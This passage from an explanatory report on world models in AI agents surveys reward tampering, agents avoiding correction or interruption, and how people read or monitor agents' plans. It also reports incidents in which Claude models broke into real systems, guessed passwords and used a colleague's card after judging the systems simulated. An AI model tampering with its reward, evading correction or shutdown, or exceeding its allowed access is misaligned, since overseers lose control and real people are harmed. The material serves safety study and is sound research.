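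The proof rules out a perfect predictor, but an imperfect one can still be useful. Code World Model correctly predicted whether a program would finish for about 94% of 230 small programs, half of which never finish. The CodeGen Team warns that this accuracy may not carry over to real software, where there can be a thousand loops that finish for every one that doesn't. At that ratio, a model that was right 94% of the time about both kinds would raise about 60 false alarms for each loop that never finishes.

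A program's running time is also hard to predict, partly because it depends on the processor and on what else the machine is doing. In a separate test by Imgrund and colleagues, both models underestimated the running time in 95% of cases. Some scripts that were predicted to finish within a second ran for tens of minutes. An agent that relies on such an estimate could tie up a machine that other people need.

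Chance is another permanent limit on prediction. Suppose one process copies a folder to a backup while another deletes the original. The operating system's scheduling determines which runs first, and the order can change between runs. A good model could estimate the chance of each order, but a single prediction shows only one of them. Repeating the prediction may reveal that the files could be lost, but it won't reliably show how often, because language models are biased when they imitate random choices.

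Training also can't teach a model the current state of a particular machine. In one example, both models predicted that a recent option for a standard disk-usage command would work, but it failed because the test machine ran an older version. Developers can reduce such errors by giving the model details of the machine or letting it look them up. Even then, a website or network connection can change between the prediction and the real command.

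Better training could reduce other errors. Language models lose count when an output is very long, follow stray instructions in the text they process, and predict that a program will do what its name suggests. On scripts with misleading names or structure, Qwen-AgentWorld predicted 91% of outputs correctly and Code World Model 31%. The models are similar in size, so training probably explains part of the difference, although both received instructions written for Qwen-AgentWorld. Training on more examples of failed commands might reduce the bias towards success, as deliberate failures did for robots, but this study did not test that.

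### Choosing between a predicted test and a real copy

Instead of predicting a result, an agent can run the command in an isolated copy of the system and then discard the copy. The clean-up command would delete the copy's system programs, exposing the mistake without harming the original. But the copy has to match the agent's machine. In a standard GitHub Actions container, the variable would be set, so the clean-up would look as harmless as it did in the prediction.

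When an accurate copy is available, it is usually the better test because it runs the real code. It also need not cost more than a world model. The CodeGen Team had to build more than 35,000 container images to collect its data, but developers can reuse an image once it exists. A world model has to process the history and generate the output again for each prediction. Zuo and colleagues say the reasons to use a world model are its control over training conditions and its ability to imitate systems on which trial runs are impossible, not saving money.

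Many systems are hard to copy. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) describes company workspaces with millions of records under different privacy rules. An agent also can't safely try out several plans on the live system. If one plan deletes a customer record, the record will be missing when the agent tries the others, and the company may not be able to restore it.

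Discarding a copy restores deleted files and changed settings, but it can't recall an email or a payment that has already gone out. Predicting the result of sending an email avoids this problem because no email is sent. Developers who use copies have to cut them off from outside services or replace those services with stand-ins, which may behave differently from the real ones. The isolation also has to work, since agents have broken into real systems that they mistook for simulated ones, as a later section describes.

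Li and colleagues propose a compromise in which the world model may read the live system but not change it. For each imagined command, a language model makes up to six read-only queries, such as looking up a record or listing a folder. It then writes the predicted result, using a short program when the output must be exact. In the clean-up example, one query could show that the workspace variable is empty.

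Choosing each query after seeing the last result can greatly reduce the number of reads a program needs. A customer record may point to an account, the account to a policy, and the policy to the exception that decides what happens. If there are *D* such lookups and each could lead to any of *K* items, a program that uses each result to choose the next read needs at most *D* + 1 reads. A program that has to choose all its reads in advance may need nearly *K*ᴰ. With three lookups and ten possibilities at each, the first program needs at most 4 reads, while the second may need nearly 1,000.

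The researchers compared this method with two that can't query the system. With each method, an agent built on the same small Qwen model simulated 16 complete attempts at a task and chose one to carry out. The table shows how often the chosen attempt succeeded in the real test environment.

| Task | Prediction from a fixed description | Qwen-AgentWorld | Prediction with read-only queries |
|---|---|---|---|
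| Airline customer service | 52% | 64% | 76% |
| Retail customer service | 14% | 62% | 80% |
| Everyday apps, hardest level | 6% | 13% | 33% |
| Office work across three programs | 7% | 33% | 42% |

Read-only queries beat Qwen-AgentWorld by an average of 12.4 percentage points across all the task sets and numbers of attempts. In a cost comparison on office tasks, the queries used no more text than the other methods. Choosing among attempts that had actually been run still gave better results. Combining four predictions for each step narrowed the gap.

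Like the robots' success rates, these figures measure completed tasks, not prevented damage. The queries also show only the system's current state, so the model has to infer what earlier imagined commands would have changed. If the first command in a plan would clear the workspace variable and the second would run the clean-up, a query would still show the variable as set.

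## How do agents that plan in a simulator behave differently from agents that act directly?

An agent that acts directly usually has to try a harmful shortcut by chance before reward can reinforce it. An agent that plans in a world model can find a shortcut it has never tried, because it only has to predict that the shortcut will earn reward. An accurate model gives the agent fewer false predictions to exploit, but it may increase the danger from shortcuts that do earn reward in ways the designers never intended, because it helps the agent find them.

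Suppose a camera points at the shelf, and a program gives the robot arm 1 point for every step in which the picture shows a cup there. In a 100-step attempt, putting the cup on the shelf takes 10 steps and then earns 90 points. The arm could instead hold up a photograph of a cup on a shelf, which is lying on the counter. Getting it in front of the camera takes 6 steps and then earns 94 points.

If the arm has 10 possible movements at each step and only one sequence of six raises the photograph, random movements will produce it about once in a million attempts. At one attempt a minute, a direct-acting arm would need nearly two years. A planner with an accurate world model can check a million sequences without moving, then hold up the photograph on its first real attempt. A less accurate model might lead to better behaviour here. If the training recordings never showed anything covering the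 camera, the model might predict no points for the photograph, and the arm would lift the cup.

Training in imagination falls between planning in a simulator and acting directly. The policy still has to find the photograph by chance, but it can make its million attempts overnight in a fast simulator.

These invented numbers exaggerate the contrast, because direct-acting agents don't move at random for long and many shortcuts are easy to find. For example, the language model that learned to praise its own predictions during Qwen-AgentWorld training didn't need to search through possible futures to find that shortcut. Foresight matters most when a shortcut takes many steps that earn no reward by themselves, or when using it once does serious harm.

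### The rocks-and-diamonds game

Holding up the photograph is a form of reward tampering, which means gaining reward by altering the process that assigns it instead of doing the intended task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) works out when an agent has an incentive to do this. By its definition, the agent must be able to cause an event that increases the reward it observes.

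They illustrate the problem with a small game on a grid. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and its designers want it to bring only diamonds to a goal area. At each step it receives

*reward = (diamond value × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock value × rocks in the goal area)*

Diamonds should count +1 and rocks −1, but the game starts with these values reversed. A user stands on one square and corrects both values when the agent passes. On two other squares, the agent can flip the values between +1 and −1 itself, which represents editing its own reward program.

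The map has one diamond and two rocks. The table shows what each of three kinds of planner does and how many points per step it ends up with, both by its own count and by the count the designers intended.

| How the planner judges a future | What it does | Points it observes | Points by the intended count |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the reward it expects to observe | Sets both values to +1 and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
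| By its present reward function, allowing for later changes in its own behaviour | Avoids the user and collects the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| By its present reward function, ignoring such changes | Passes the user, then collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The planner that maximizes observed reward scores each future with the values that would apply then. It predicts that once it has flipped the diamond value, every object will be worth a point, so it flips the value first.

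The other two planners score every future with the values that apply now. In symbols, *f*(*s*; θ) is the reward for situation *s* under the values θ, and the two objectives are:

*observed reward: Σ f(sₜ; θₜ)*

*present reward function: Σ f(sₜ; θ*now*)*

This change removes the incentive to tamper. Suppose the planner imagines flipping the sign of the diamond's value and collecting all three objects. Under the present values, that future earns 2 points for the rocks and loses 1 for the diamond, leaving 1 point per step. Collecting only the rocks earns 2 points per step. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code.

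However, the planner in the second row also predicts what it will do after meeting the user. With the corrected values, it would clear out the rocks and bring in the diamond. Under its present values, that future is worth −1, so it walks around the user and keeps collecting rocks. This protects its mistaken reward function from correction, even though the planner never edits the function itself. Likewise, a robot arm that earns points for speed would have a reason to avoid a technician who is about to slow it down.

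The planner in the third row plans as if it will always act on its current values, so it gains nothing by flipping them or avoiding the user. On this map it passes the user, who corrects its values, and then collects the diamond as the designers intended.

These conclusions assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other agents could read the reward function, a planner might benefit from changing it to convince them that the planner will cooperate.

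### Anticipating interruption

Planning in a simulator can also make a machine harder to stop. An operator might halt a robot arm when it passes close to someone, and each halt reduces the arm's reward. A planner that predicts these halts may avoid them by choosing routes the operator can't see or by pushing the stop button out of reach. It may do this even if nobody gave it a goal of staying switched on.

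Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong addressed this problem in 2016. According to Everitt and colleagues, Orseau and Armstrong's algorithms pursue a hypothetical objective that leaves out how interruptions affect the agent's later behaviour. The planner in the third row of the table applies the same idea to changes in its reward function.

Direct-acting agents can also learn to avoid interruption, depending on how they learn. Two standard methods, SARSA and Q-learning, estimate the value of an action from what comes next:

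*SARSA: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken*

*Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action*

Suppose a short route takes the arm past the operator, who makes it retreat half the time. The arm earns 1 point if it gets through and nothing if it retreats. A route hidden from the operator always earns 0.8. Ignoring discounting, SARSA values the short route at 0.5 and comes to favour the hidden one. Q-learning values the short route at 1, because its estimate assumes that the arm will take the best next action, so it keeps using the route where the operator can intervene. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore such interventions, while some variants of SARSA may take them into account. But the SARSA arm has to be made to retreat many times before it learns to avoid the operator, whereas a planner could avoid even the first retreat.

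Planning without allowing for interruption can also be unsafe. A robot arm might set a cup down half over the edge of a shelf, planning to push it back with its next movement. If the operator stops the arm before then, the cup may fall.

In another design, the agent treats the user's corrections as evidence of what the user wants. In the rocks-and-diamonds game, this agent goes straight to the user if it knows the user is trustworthy, and then collects the diamond. It can plan for corrections without resisting them, but it may ignore a correction that it wrongly judges to be uninformative. It may also go too far in trying to learn what the user wants. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user.

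### Rewards that depend on a camera

An arm that judges futures by its present reward function can still hold up the photograph, because this leaves the function unchanged and falsifies only the picture it receives. In Everitt and colleagues' version, the agent adds fake diamonds to its own view.

A world model can help because the reward can then depend on the agent's internal estimate of the situation instead of on what its sensors show, as Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012. The arm's world model has tracked the photograph from the counter to the camera, so it can still estimate that the cup is on the counter. If the reward function uses that estimate, the arm gets no reward for putting the photograph in front of the camera. An agent without such an estimate needs a reward function that examines its whole history of observations and actions.

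This remedy works only if the reward function interprets the estimate correctly, which is difficult when the estimate is a long list of numbers in a format that a network learned during training. Retraining the world model can also change what the numbers mean. One version might represent 90% confidence that the cup is on the shelf as (0.9, 0.1), and the next as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would then reward the opposite outcome.

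### Learned values and the reward signal

The planner that tampers in the rocks-and-diamonds game predicts its reward correctly. In practice, a planner often has to learn from experience what earns reward, and it may end up pursuing something other than reward, as AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021). His agents learn both a world model and a value function, which estimates how good a predicted future is. The planner chooses the future with the highest estimated value, and it can't check that estimate against the real reward function because the events haven't happened yet.

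The value function changes when the actual reward differs from the predicted one. For the robot arm, learning might go like this:

1. The arm puts a cup on the shelf for the first time. It predicted a reward of 0 and receives 1. The update raises the value of whatever its world model was representing at that moment, such as a cup on a shelf.
2. After many successes, the arm predicts 1 and receives 1. The difference is zero, so the value function stops changing.
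3. The world model later learns that a program turns camera pictures into points. This fact also predicts reward, but there is no error left that would attach value to it.

The planner therefore keeps choosing futures in which the cup is on the shelf, and the photograph has little appeal because it doesn't put the cup there. Byrnes compares this to eating candy. People learn early in life that they like candy. When they later learn that certain brain signals accompany the pleasure, they don't automatically start to want the signals.

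This outcome isn't certain, because an update may also attach some value to the reward signal itself. Byrnes thinks a weak drive towards reward alongside other aims is more likely than a drive towards reward alone. He doesn't recommend controlling a robot with a literal reward button, but he thinks the robot might or might not try to seize the button.

A planner that doesn't pursue reward can still be hard to correct. Further updates could change its values, and it may predict that it would then stop pursuing its present aims. Byrnes expects such a planner to interfere with the updates by default, unless training also leads it to value being updated. A planner that interferes would behave like the one that walks around the user, even though it started from learned values rather than a reward function written by the designers.

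Alex Turner makes a related argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. He imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to put the trash there. If the robot later works out what the button does, it can predict that pressing the button itself would train it to press buttons instead of clearing trash. Since its learned values favour clearing trash, it doesn't press the button.

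Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will eventually find the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that they don't apply to real agents, because an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. Direct-acting agents differ from planners for the same reason, since they have to stumble on a shortcut before they can learn to take it. In September 2023, Turner added a note that the essay is about training without a world model using policy gradients, which adjust a policy to make rewarded actions more likely.

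In an online discussion titled *When is reward ever the optimization target*, one contributor argued that the claim is too strong even with this restriction. The contributor described two networks that learn, without a world model, to choose between two levers when only the left one gives a reward. The first network doesn't see its past rewards and learns always to choose left, so it continues to do so if the reward moves to the right lever. The second has a memory and sees its past rewards. After the same change, it might choose left five times and then switch to the right lever without further training, because it has learned a procedure for tracking which lever gives a reward. Training without planning can therefore produce an agent that adapts its choices to reward.

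Other contributors discussed agents that plan explicitly. One argued that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, does optimize for reward because it searches for moves with the highest expected result. Another expected capable planners to pursue future reward more strictly than people do, because the planners can estimate it more accurately.

Much of this disagreement depends on how a planner scores its predicted futures. AlphaZero has the rules of its game built in, so it can identify a real win. V-JEPA 2 scores a future by its distance from a goal picture and uses no reward signal. Other planners learn to predict reward from recordings, and the recordings may not determine what those planners will pursue. If every picture that earned a point showed a cup on a shelf, one model could learn that reward comes from the cup being on the shelf, and another that it comes from the picture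 showing it there. Both fit the data, but the first leads a robot arm to lift the cup onto the shelf, and the second leads it to hold up a photograph of the cup there. Everitt and Byrnes therefore describe two possible results of the same training, and only a test with the photograph would show which had occurred.

### LeCun's built-in objectives

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and the founder of AMI Labs, wants designers to write a planner's basic objectives themselves. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) outlines his design. A cost module gives a number to each situation that the world model predicts, and the planner tries to keep that number low. Part of this module is hard-wired, and another part, the critic, learns to predict future values of the hard-wired cost.

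Slides by LeCun (2023) add "guardrail objectives", which they define as unchangeable terms that ensure safety. In 2024, LeCun described the aim as systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In his April 2026 lecture at Brown University, the planner minimizes

*task cost of the final situation + guardrail costs of the situations along the way*

For the robot arm, the task cost could be the cup's distance from the shelf. A guardrail could add a large cost whenever the gripper comes within 10 centimetres of a hand. The hand would then affect the cost at every step, whereas V-JEPA 2's score depends only on the goal picture. Engineers could increase the distance to 20 centimetres, and the next plan would use the new distance without retraining. A direct-acting policy has no single term to adjust in this way. The guardrail still depends on the world model, so it does nothing if the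 model has lost track of the hand.

LeCun still defends this approach. In October 2026, the Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported on a talk he gave in Seoul after several security incidents involving AI agents. He said the incidents mainly exposed flaws in existing safeguards, and that better architecture and safety engineering could control the risks.

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Byrnes objects that LeCun hasn't explained which cost functions would make a capable planner safe. He examines the examples in LeCun's 2022 position paper, including hunger, pain and curiosity. A robot that minimizes "hunger", meaning a low battery, may predict that people won't always recharge it, which gives it a reason to gain control over its own power supply. Pain and curiosity create similar incentives.

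LeCun also suggests social drives, such as a lower cost when nearby people are happy. He doesn't explain how to build them, so Byrnes considers one possible method. People watch video from the robot and score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. The designers train a network to predict these scores, then freeze it and install it as part of the cost module.

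A machine that plans would search for futures that this network scores highly, whether or not people would approve of them. Byrnes gives the example of people strapped to beds who receive a constant supply of heroin and thank the machine for it. In a milder example, the machine makes films of happy people and adjusts their visual texture until the network gives them abnormally high scores. Freezing the network prevents the machine from rewriting it, but the machine can still find situations that the network misjudges. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, an unchangeable cost rules out tampering with the reward function but not with its inputs. The critic is another source of error, because it must estimate the costs of plans unlike anything in its experience.

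LeCun's paper says that the hard-wired cost must also be closed to outside changes. This would protect the cost from attackers but make a mistake in it harder to correct.

Byrnes had to guess at the details of the proposal. He accepts that social drives are possible in principle, since most people have them, but he considers how they work an open problem and says nobody knows for sure that the technical problem can be solved. One response, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to LeCun's design that might meet the objection. The objection is stronger for broad aims such as making people happy, which nobody knows how to measure reliably, than for a narrow rule such as keeping a robot's gripper away from a person's hand. Explicit guardrails are a real advantage for a robot with one limited task, compared with a policy whose safe behaviour depends entirely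 on training, but they are much less reassuring for a general agent that can look for ways around them.

### Predictive models inside direct-acting agents

The difference between agents that plan in a simulator and agents that act directly becomes less clear as agents become more general. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if it can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, with performance within a set distance of the best possible. The agent's policy contains all the information needed to simulate the environment, even if its designers never built a world model.

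The proof shows how to recover this information by giving the agent different goals and observing its choices. For example, someone could offer a robot arm a choice of two goals. It achieves the first if a cup slips at most *k* times in 100 lifts, and the second if the cup slips more often. The arm's first movement shows which goal it has chosen. A competent agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve, so if the arm's choice switches when *k* is about 5, its policy implies a slip rate of about 5%. Repeating this for other actions and situations gradually reveals a complete model.

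The estimate improves when the agent can handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) describes the error in the original theorem as proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* measures how many steps of planning the goals require. The model recovered from an agent that can handle goals four times as long therefore has about half the error. The original proof requires that the agent can observe the full state of its environment, but the 2026 paper extends the result to agents that observe only part of that state and to less general agents.

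The theorem doesn't show that an agent uses this information to compare possible futures before acting. A policy could contain accurate information about slipping cups and still choose each movement by habit. The theorem also implies little about narrow agents, such as one that only drives a simulated racing car. But a general agent without an explicit world model may still be able to foresee a shortcut. An explicit model at least gives people predictions they can try to inspect (see the next section).

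### Few direct comparisons

Very few experiments compare how often planners and direct-acting agents tamper with their rewards. Everitt and colleagues reason about agents that act optimally and leave it to later work to test whether practical learning algorithms behave the same way. The replies to Turner rely mainly on small examples and analogies with people.

The experiments in earlier sections compared other things. Rahtz and colleagues' apple-collecting experiment, for example, measured safety during learning and success at the task, and neither agent could alter its reward. The planner and the direct-acting agent also learned from different kinds of data, so planning can't explain the whole difference in their results.

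A fairer test would give both kinds of agent the same task, reward and opportunity to tamper, then vary the number of steps that tampering takes. If foresight makes the difference, the direct-acting agent should find this shortcut less often as it gets longer, while the planner should keep finding it until it is longer than the planner's rollouts. DeepMind has published code for the rocks-and-diamonds game, so a small version of this test would take few resources to run.

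The results might not apply to agents built on language models. These models are trained on text about rewards, buttons and tampering before any reward-based training begins, so they may not need to find a shortcut by chance or by searching in a simulator. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that he had not yet analysed how starting from a language model would affect his argument.

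## Can people read an agent's plan before it acts?

People can read some agents' plans, and a program can use those plans to predict the agents' next moves fairly well. But the best evidence comes from a puzzle game, and several recent robot designs no longer generate a predicted future that people could look at.

Reviewing plans might work because a decision-time planner simulates actions before it takes them. Before the robot arm holds up the photograph of a cup, that movement has to appear in one of its rollouts, and the planner has to rank that rollout first. Someone who saw the rollout in time could stop the arm. With a direct-acting policy, a reviewer sees only the next motor commands, which may look harmless by themselves. This kind of review checks what an already trained agent is about to do, unlike the human labels on imagined dangers described earlier, which shape an agent during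 training.

A plan contains a forecast of the agent's actions and the world model's forecast of their results. Either can be wrong. The agent may change its plan after one movement, or it may follow the plan exactly and get a different result.

Some new robot policies, called world action models, generate a list of actions together with a video of the expected result. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the actions of one such model, Nvidia's DreamZero, closely match its videos, and gives examples from tasks absent from its training. This suggests that the video is a fair guide to what the robot will try to do, but not necessarily to what will happen when it tries.

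### Predicting an agent's next moves

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) measured how much an agent's plan reveals about its future actions. It used Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

The researchers trained four kinds of agent and recorded up to 50,000 moves by each. They then trained a separate network, the predictor, to predict the agent's exact next five moves on new levels and whether it would step on a certain blue square within those five moves. The blue square was a randomly chosen empty tile that had no effect on the game. The predictor was first given only the current board and move, then also information from inside the agent.

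| Agent | How it chooses a move | What the predictor could read | Help in predicting five moves | Help with the blue square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Searches a world model | The rollout it searched most | Large: 40% → 87% correct | Large |
| Thinker | Has learned how to consult a world model | All its rollouts | Large | Large |
| DRC | Has no world model, but computes in several rounds per move | Activations after each round | Moderate | None |
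| IMPALA | Has no world model and shows no sign of planning | Activations in one late layer | Moderate | None |

A forecast counted as correct only if all five moves were right, so 87% is a strong result, but about one forecast in eight still contained a mistake. One possible reason is that MuZero searches again before every move, which may change the rollout it favours. Chung and colleagues warn that false alarms could lead people to shut down an agent that was about to behave well. The study also doesn't show how well a person could read the plans, because it used a neural network trained on thousands of examples of the same agent's play.

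The blue square resembles a hazard that the designers left out of the reward. Activations from DRC and IMPALA didn't help predict visits to it, probably because those agents had no reason to represent it. The planners' world models represented it only because the researchers had trained them to reproduce the whole board. The researchers used these models in place of MuZero's usual one, which only has to predict what matters for play. With the usual model, the planned moves would still be readable, but the predicted states might not include the blue square.

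The researchers also simulated DRC and IMPALA. They trained a world model that the agents never used, ran each policy in it for five steps, and gave the result to the predictor. This worked even better than reading the planners' rollouts, because the model was a nearly perfect copy of the game. So people can foresee an agent's behaviour even if it doesn't plan, as long as they have an accurate simulator to run it in.

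Accurate simulators are rare outside games, so the team made the world models worse by shrinking the network, making the game randomly ignore a quarter of the agent's moves, or displaying the player up to one step from its true position. Predictions of the next five moves generally lost less accuracy when they were based on plans than on simulation. The researchers suggest that a planner can choose sensible moves without predicting every detail of the board, whereas a policy running in a poor simulator encounters boards unlike any it has seen and behaves strangely. For the blue square, neither method was consistently better, and the smaller model sometimes left the square out of its predictions.

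For the robot arm, this suggests that a plan made with a poor world model may still show which way the gripper will go, even if it is wrong about what the gripper will hit. A reviewer could then compare the planned path with the hand's position on a separate camera. The evidence for this is limited, though, because it comes from one game, and the tests with poor models used only one agent of each kind.

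### Finding plans inside a network

DRC has no explicit world model, yet it plays Sokoban as if it planned ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in its activations, the numbers the network computes while choosing a move.

They guessed that the agent might keep two facts about each square of the board: the direction from which it will next enter the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values, namely up, down, left, right and never. To test the guess, they trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers. A probe takes the 32 activations *g* that belong to one square and gives each value *k* a score:

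*score of k = w*ₖ *· g*

The probe's answer is the option with the highest score. A probe has only 160 adjustable numbers, so it has little capacity to work out a plan by itself. Probes that read the activations did far better than probes that read the board directly, which indicates that the agent had already computed the information.

The answers, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes changed when the first route was blocked. The decoded plans became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before playing.

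A network can hold information that it never uses, so the team also edited the plans. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector *w*ₖ to the activations to mark the short route "never" and place an arrow at the start of the long one. Editing the network's last layer sent the agent the long way in 98.8% of levels and made it push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random vectors of similar size succeeded in 28% and 4%. This is strong evidence that the agent acts on these plans.

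DRC's activations helped Chung and colleagues only moderately, perhaps because they trained their agent on a tenth as many moves as Bush and colleagues did, and their predictor had to learn what the activations meant. Bush and colleagues chose what their probes would look for. That is easy in Sokoban, where everything happens on a grid and a plan is a set of pushes. For a robot arm, someone would have to think of testing whether the network represents "the gripper will pass through the space where the hand is", and a probe for that wouldn't reveal a plan to hold up a photograph. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in another game and in another type of network, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

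### Plans with no viewable form

People can read the moves MuZero plans but not the situations it expects, because its world model predicts a list of numbers instead of a picture. Wang and colleagues warn in their safety survey that information about hazards can be hard to audit in compact states like this.

One remedy is to train a decoder, a second network that turns the numbers back into a picture. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) did this for two board games and three Atari video games in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, with little overall effect on how well MuZero played. The decoded boards were mostly right for a few moves ahead but blurred by 20. The decoded pictures of the video games were worse. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, the ball could be missing even from the decoded picture of the present moment. In all three video games, the pictures showed small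 moving objects less reliably the further ahead the model predicted.

MuZero still played well, partly because its search corrected for some of the errors, so a reviewer who sees a faulty picture can't assume that the decision is faulty too. Also, if the decoded picture shows no hand on the counter, the world model may no longer represent the hand, or the decoder may have failed to draw it.

### Convincing videos of the wrong future

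A model that predicts video avoids the decoding problem, but its videos can mislead people. The world models that MiraBench tested often showed a successful grasp when the commands should have led to a dropped object, and a person who watched such a video would approve the action.

A program can check whether a predicted video fits the robot's commands. The method in *Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) uses a separate network to infer from the video which movements the robot would have to make, then compares these with the movements the robot proposes to make. A good match shows that the video and the commands describe the same motion, but the paper acknowledges that the real world may still not follow the video.

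*Is the Future Compatible?* (Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) compared the futures that world action models predicted with what happened when simulated robots carried out the actions. Predictions tended to be more accurate in successful attempts. On tasks where this was true on average, a simple classifier using only prediction accuracy could rank a random success above a random failure about 77% of the time for one model and 88% for another. On other tasks, such as turning on a faucet, predictions were more accurate on average for failures, because when the robot stalled, the model correctly predicted that nothing would move.

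This score is available only after the robot has acted, which is too late for anyone to veto the action. As a substitute, Ruan and colleagues generate several futures in advance and favour the candidate that agrees best with the rest. This raised average success from 66.6% to 67.3% on one set of simulated tasks and from 90.2% to 93.0% on another. Agreement is weak evidence of safety, however, because all the futures come from the same model, and if that model has lost track of the hand, every future will show an empty counter.

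### Policies that produce no plan

A policy trained in imagination, such as Dreamer 4's, chooses its actions without generating a rollout, so a reviewer has no plan to read. Developers who still have the world model can run the policy in it a few steps ahead to preview its actions, as Chung and colleagues did with agents that don't plan. But the errors in the world model that misled the policy in training would also mislead the reviewer.

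World action models may also stop producing futures that people can view, because generating video is slow. In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to predict video but had it skip generating the video when choosing actions. It succeeded in 91.8% of attempts on a set of simulated two-armed tasks. Two versions that generated the video scored 90.6% and 91.3%, while a version that never learned to predict video scored 83.8%. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning to predict video, so a developer who drops the video at run time loses little performance on these tasks.

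Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, tested policies under changed conditions, such as different camera angles, lighting and object layouts. A policy that generated video of the future succeeded 67.7% of the time, compared with 53.8% for one that didn't. Video generators of this type start from random noise and clean it up in steps, and nearly all the advantage came from the first step, before any picture had formed. The team's own design stops after that step. It succeeded 79.5% of the time and ran 3.8 times as fast as the policy that generated the full video. *iWAM* (2026) likewise uses a single pass through a video network without producing a future scene. In these designs, the network computes something useful about the future but produces no video that a person could watch.

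Language-model agents often write out their reasoning before they act, and monitoring programs read this text along with the agents' actions. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

### Too fast for a person

A clear and accurate plan is of little use to a person who has no time to read it. DreamZero generates a new block of actions about seven times a second. Ye and colleagues made it 38 times faster to reach that rate, because a robot that waits for its plan can't respond smoothly to its surroundings. V-JEPA 2 takes 16 seconds per action, which would leave time to glance at each plan, though its developers would want to remove that delay. A person could instead approve the whole task at the start, but the robot would replace the approved plan as soon as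 the next camera images came in.

A program can check an agent's predictions fast enough to keep up with its actions. *When to Trust Imagination* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that compares a robot's predicted future with what its cameras then record. The robot continues with its plan while the two agree and makes a new one when they diverge. Across six tasks on a physical robot, this raised average success by about 9% over a baseline policy and cut the number of times the robot had to run its main model by 74%.

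This program detects when a plan stops matching reality. A harmful plan that unfolds as predicted would pass, including one in which the arm picks up the photograph and holds it in front of the camera. To catch such a plan, the reviewer also needs a rule about which actions or outcomes are unacceptable. A later section covers automatic checks that apply such rules.

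## What happens when an agent mistakes reality for a simulation?

An agent that wrongly concludes it is in a simulation may do harm because it expects its actions to have no real consequences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In two of them, the models repeatedly described the real internet as simulated. None of these agents planned with a learned world model, so the cases are only indirect evidence about agents that rehearse their actions. But they show that an agent can correctly predict what a command will do and still misjudge whether it will affect anyone.

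### How practice can teach that harm doesn't count

When a robot arm hits a person's hand in a world model, the rollout ends and the next one starts with the hand unhurt. Unless the designers penalize contact, the arm learns that hitting the hand has no consequences, and it may act the same way around a real person.

A different problem arises when the agent can tell simulation from reality. Suppose a robot arm trains partly in a world model and partly on a real counter, and simulated fingers always look slightly blurred. The designers penalize contact in the simulator, but the real arm has no sensor that registers it. The policy that earns the most reward is careful around blurred fingers and fast around sharp ones. It would pass every safety test in the simulator and still hit people. If only real contact carried a penalty, the arm would look reckless in the simulator and behave well in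 reality. The arm can learn either behavior without a concept of simulation, because blur is a feature of the image that predicts reward.

An agent that reasons about its situation can behave differently in the two settings even without such training. Let *q* be the probability it assigns to being in a simulation, *B* the benefit of an action for its task, and *H* the harm the action would do in reality. If the agent ignores simulated harm, it acts whenever

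*B > (1 − q) × H*

If an action has a benefit of 1 whether or not it is simulated, and a harm of 10 only if it is real, the agent acts once *q*, the probability it assigns to being in a simulation, exceeds 0.9. The safety of the decision therefore depends on how accurate that probability is.

Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards concluding that they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because many of their training environments are simulated. In about 0.025% of the reward-based training episodes of one model, Claude Mythos 5, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and excused it on the grounds that the website or application wasn't real. These episodes were concentrated in a group of tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, and flaws in some of those tasks made the intended solution unavailable. The model guessed passwords, reset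 other people's accounts and, in one case, paid with a colleague's credit card. The model was right that these environments were simulated. The behaviour became less common during training, which is evidence that the rewards were not reinforcing it.

### Cues that give a simulator away

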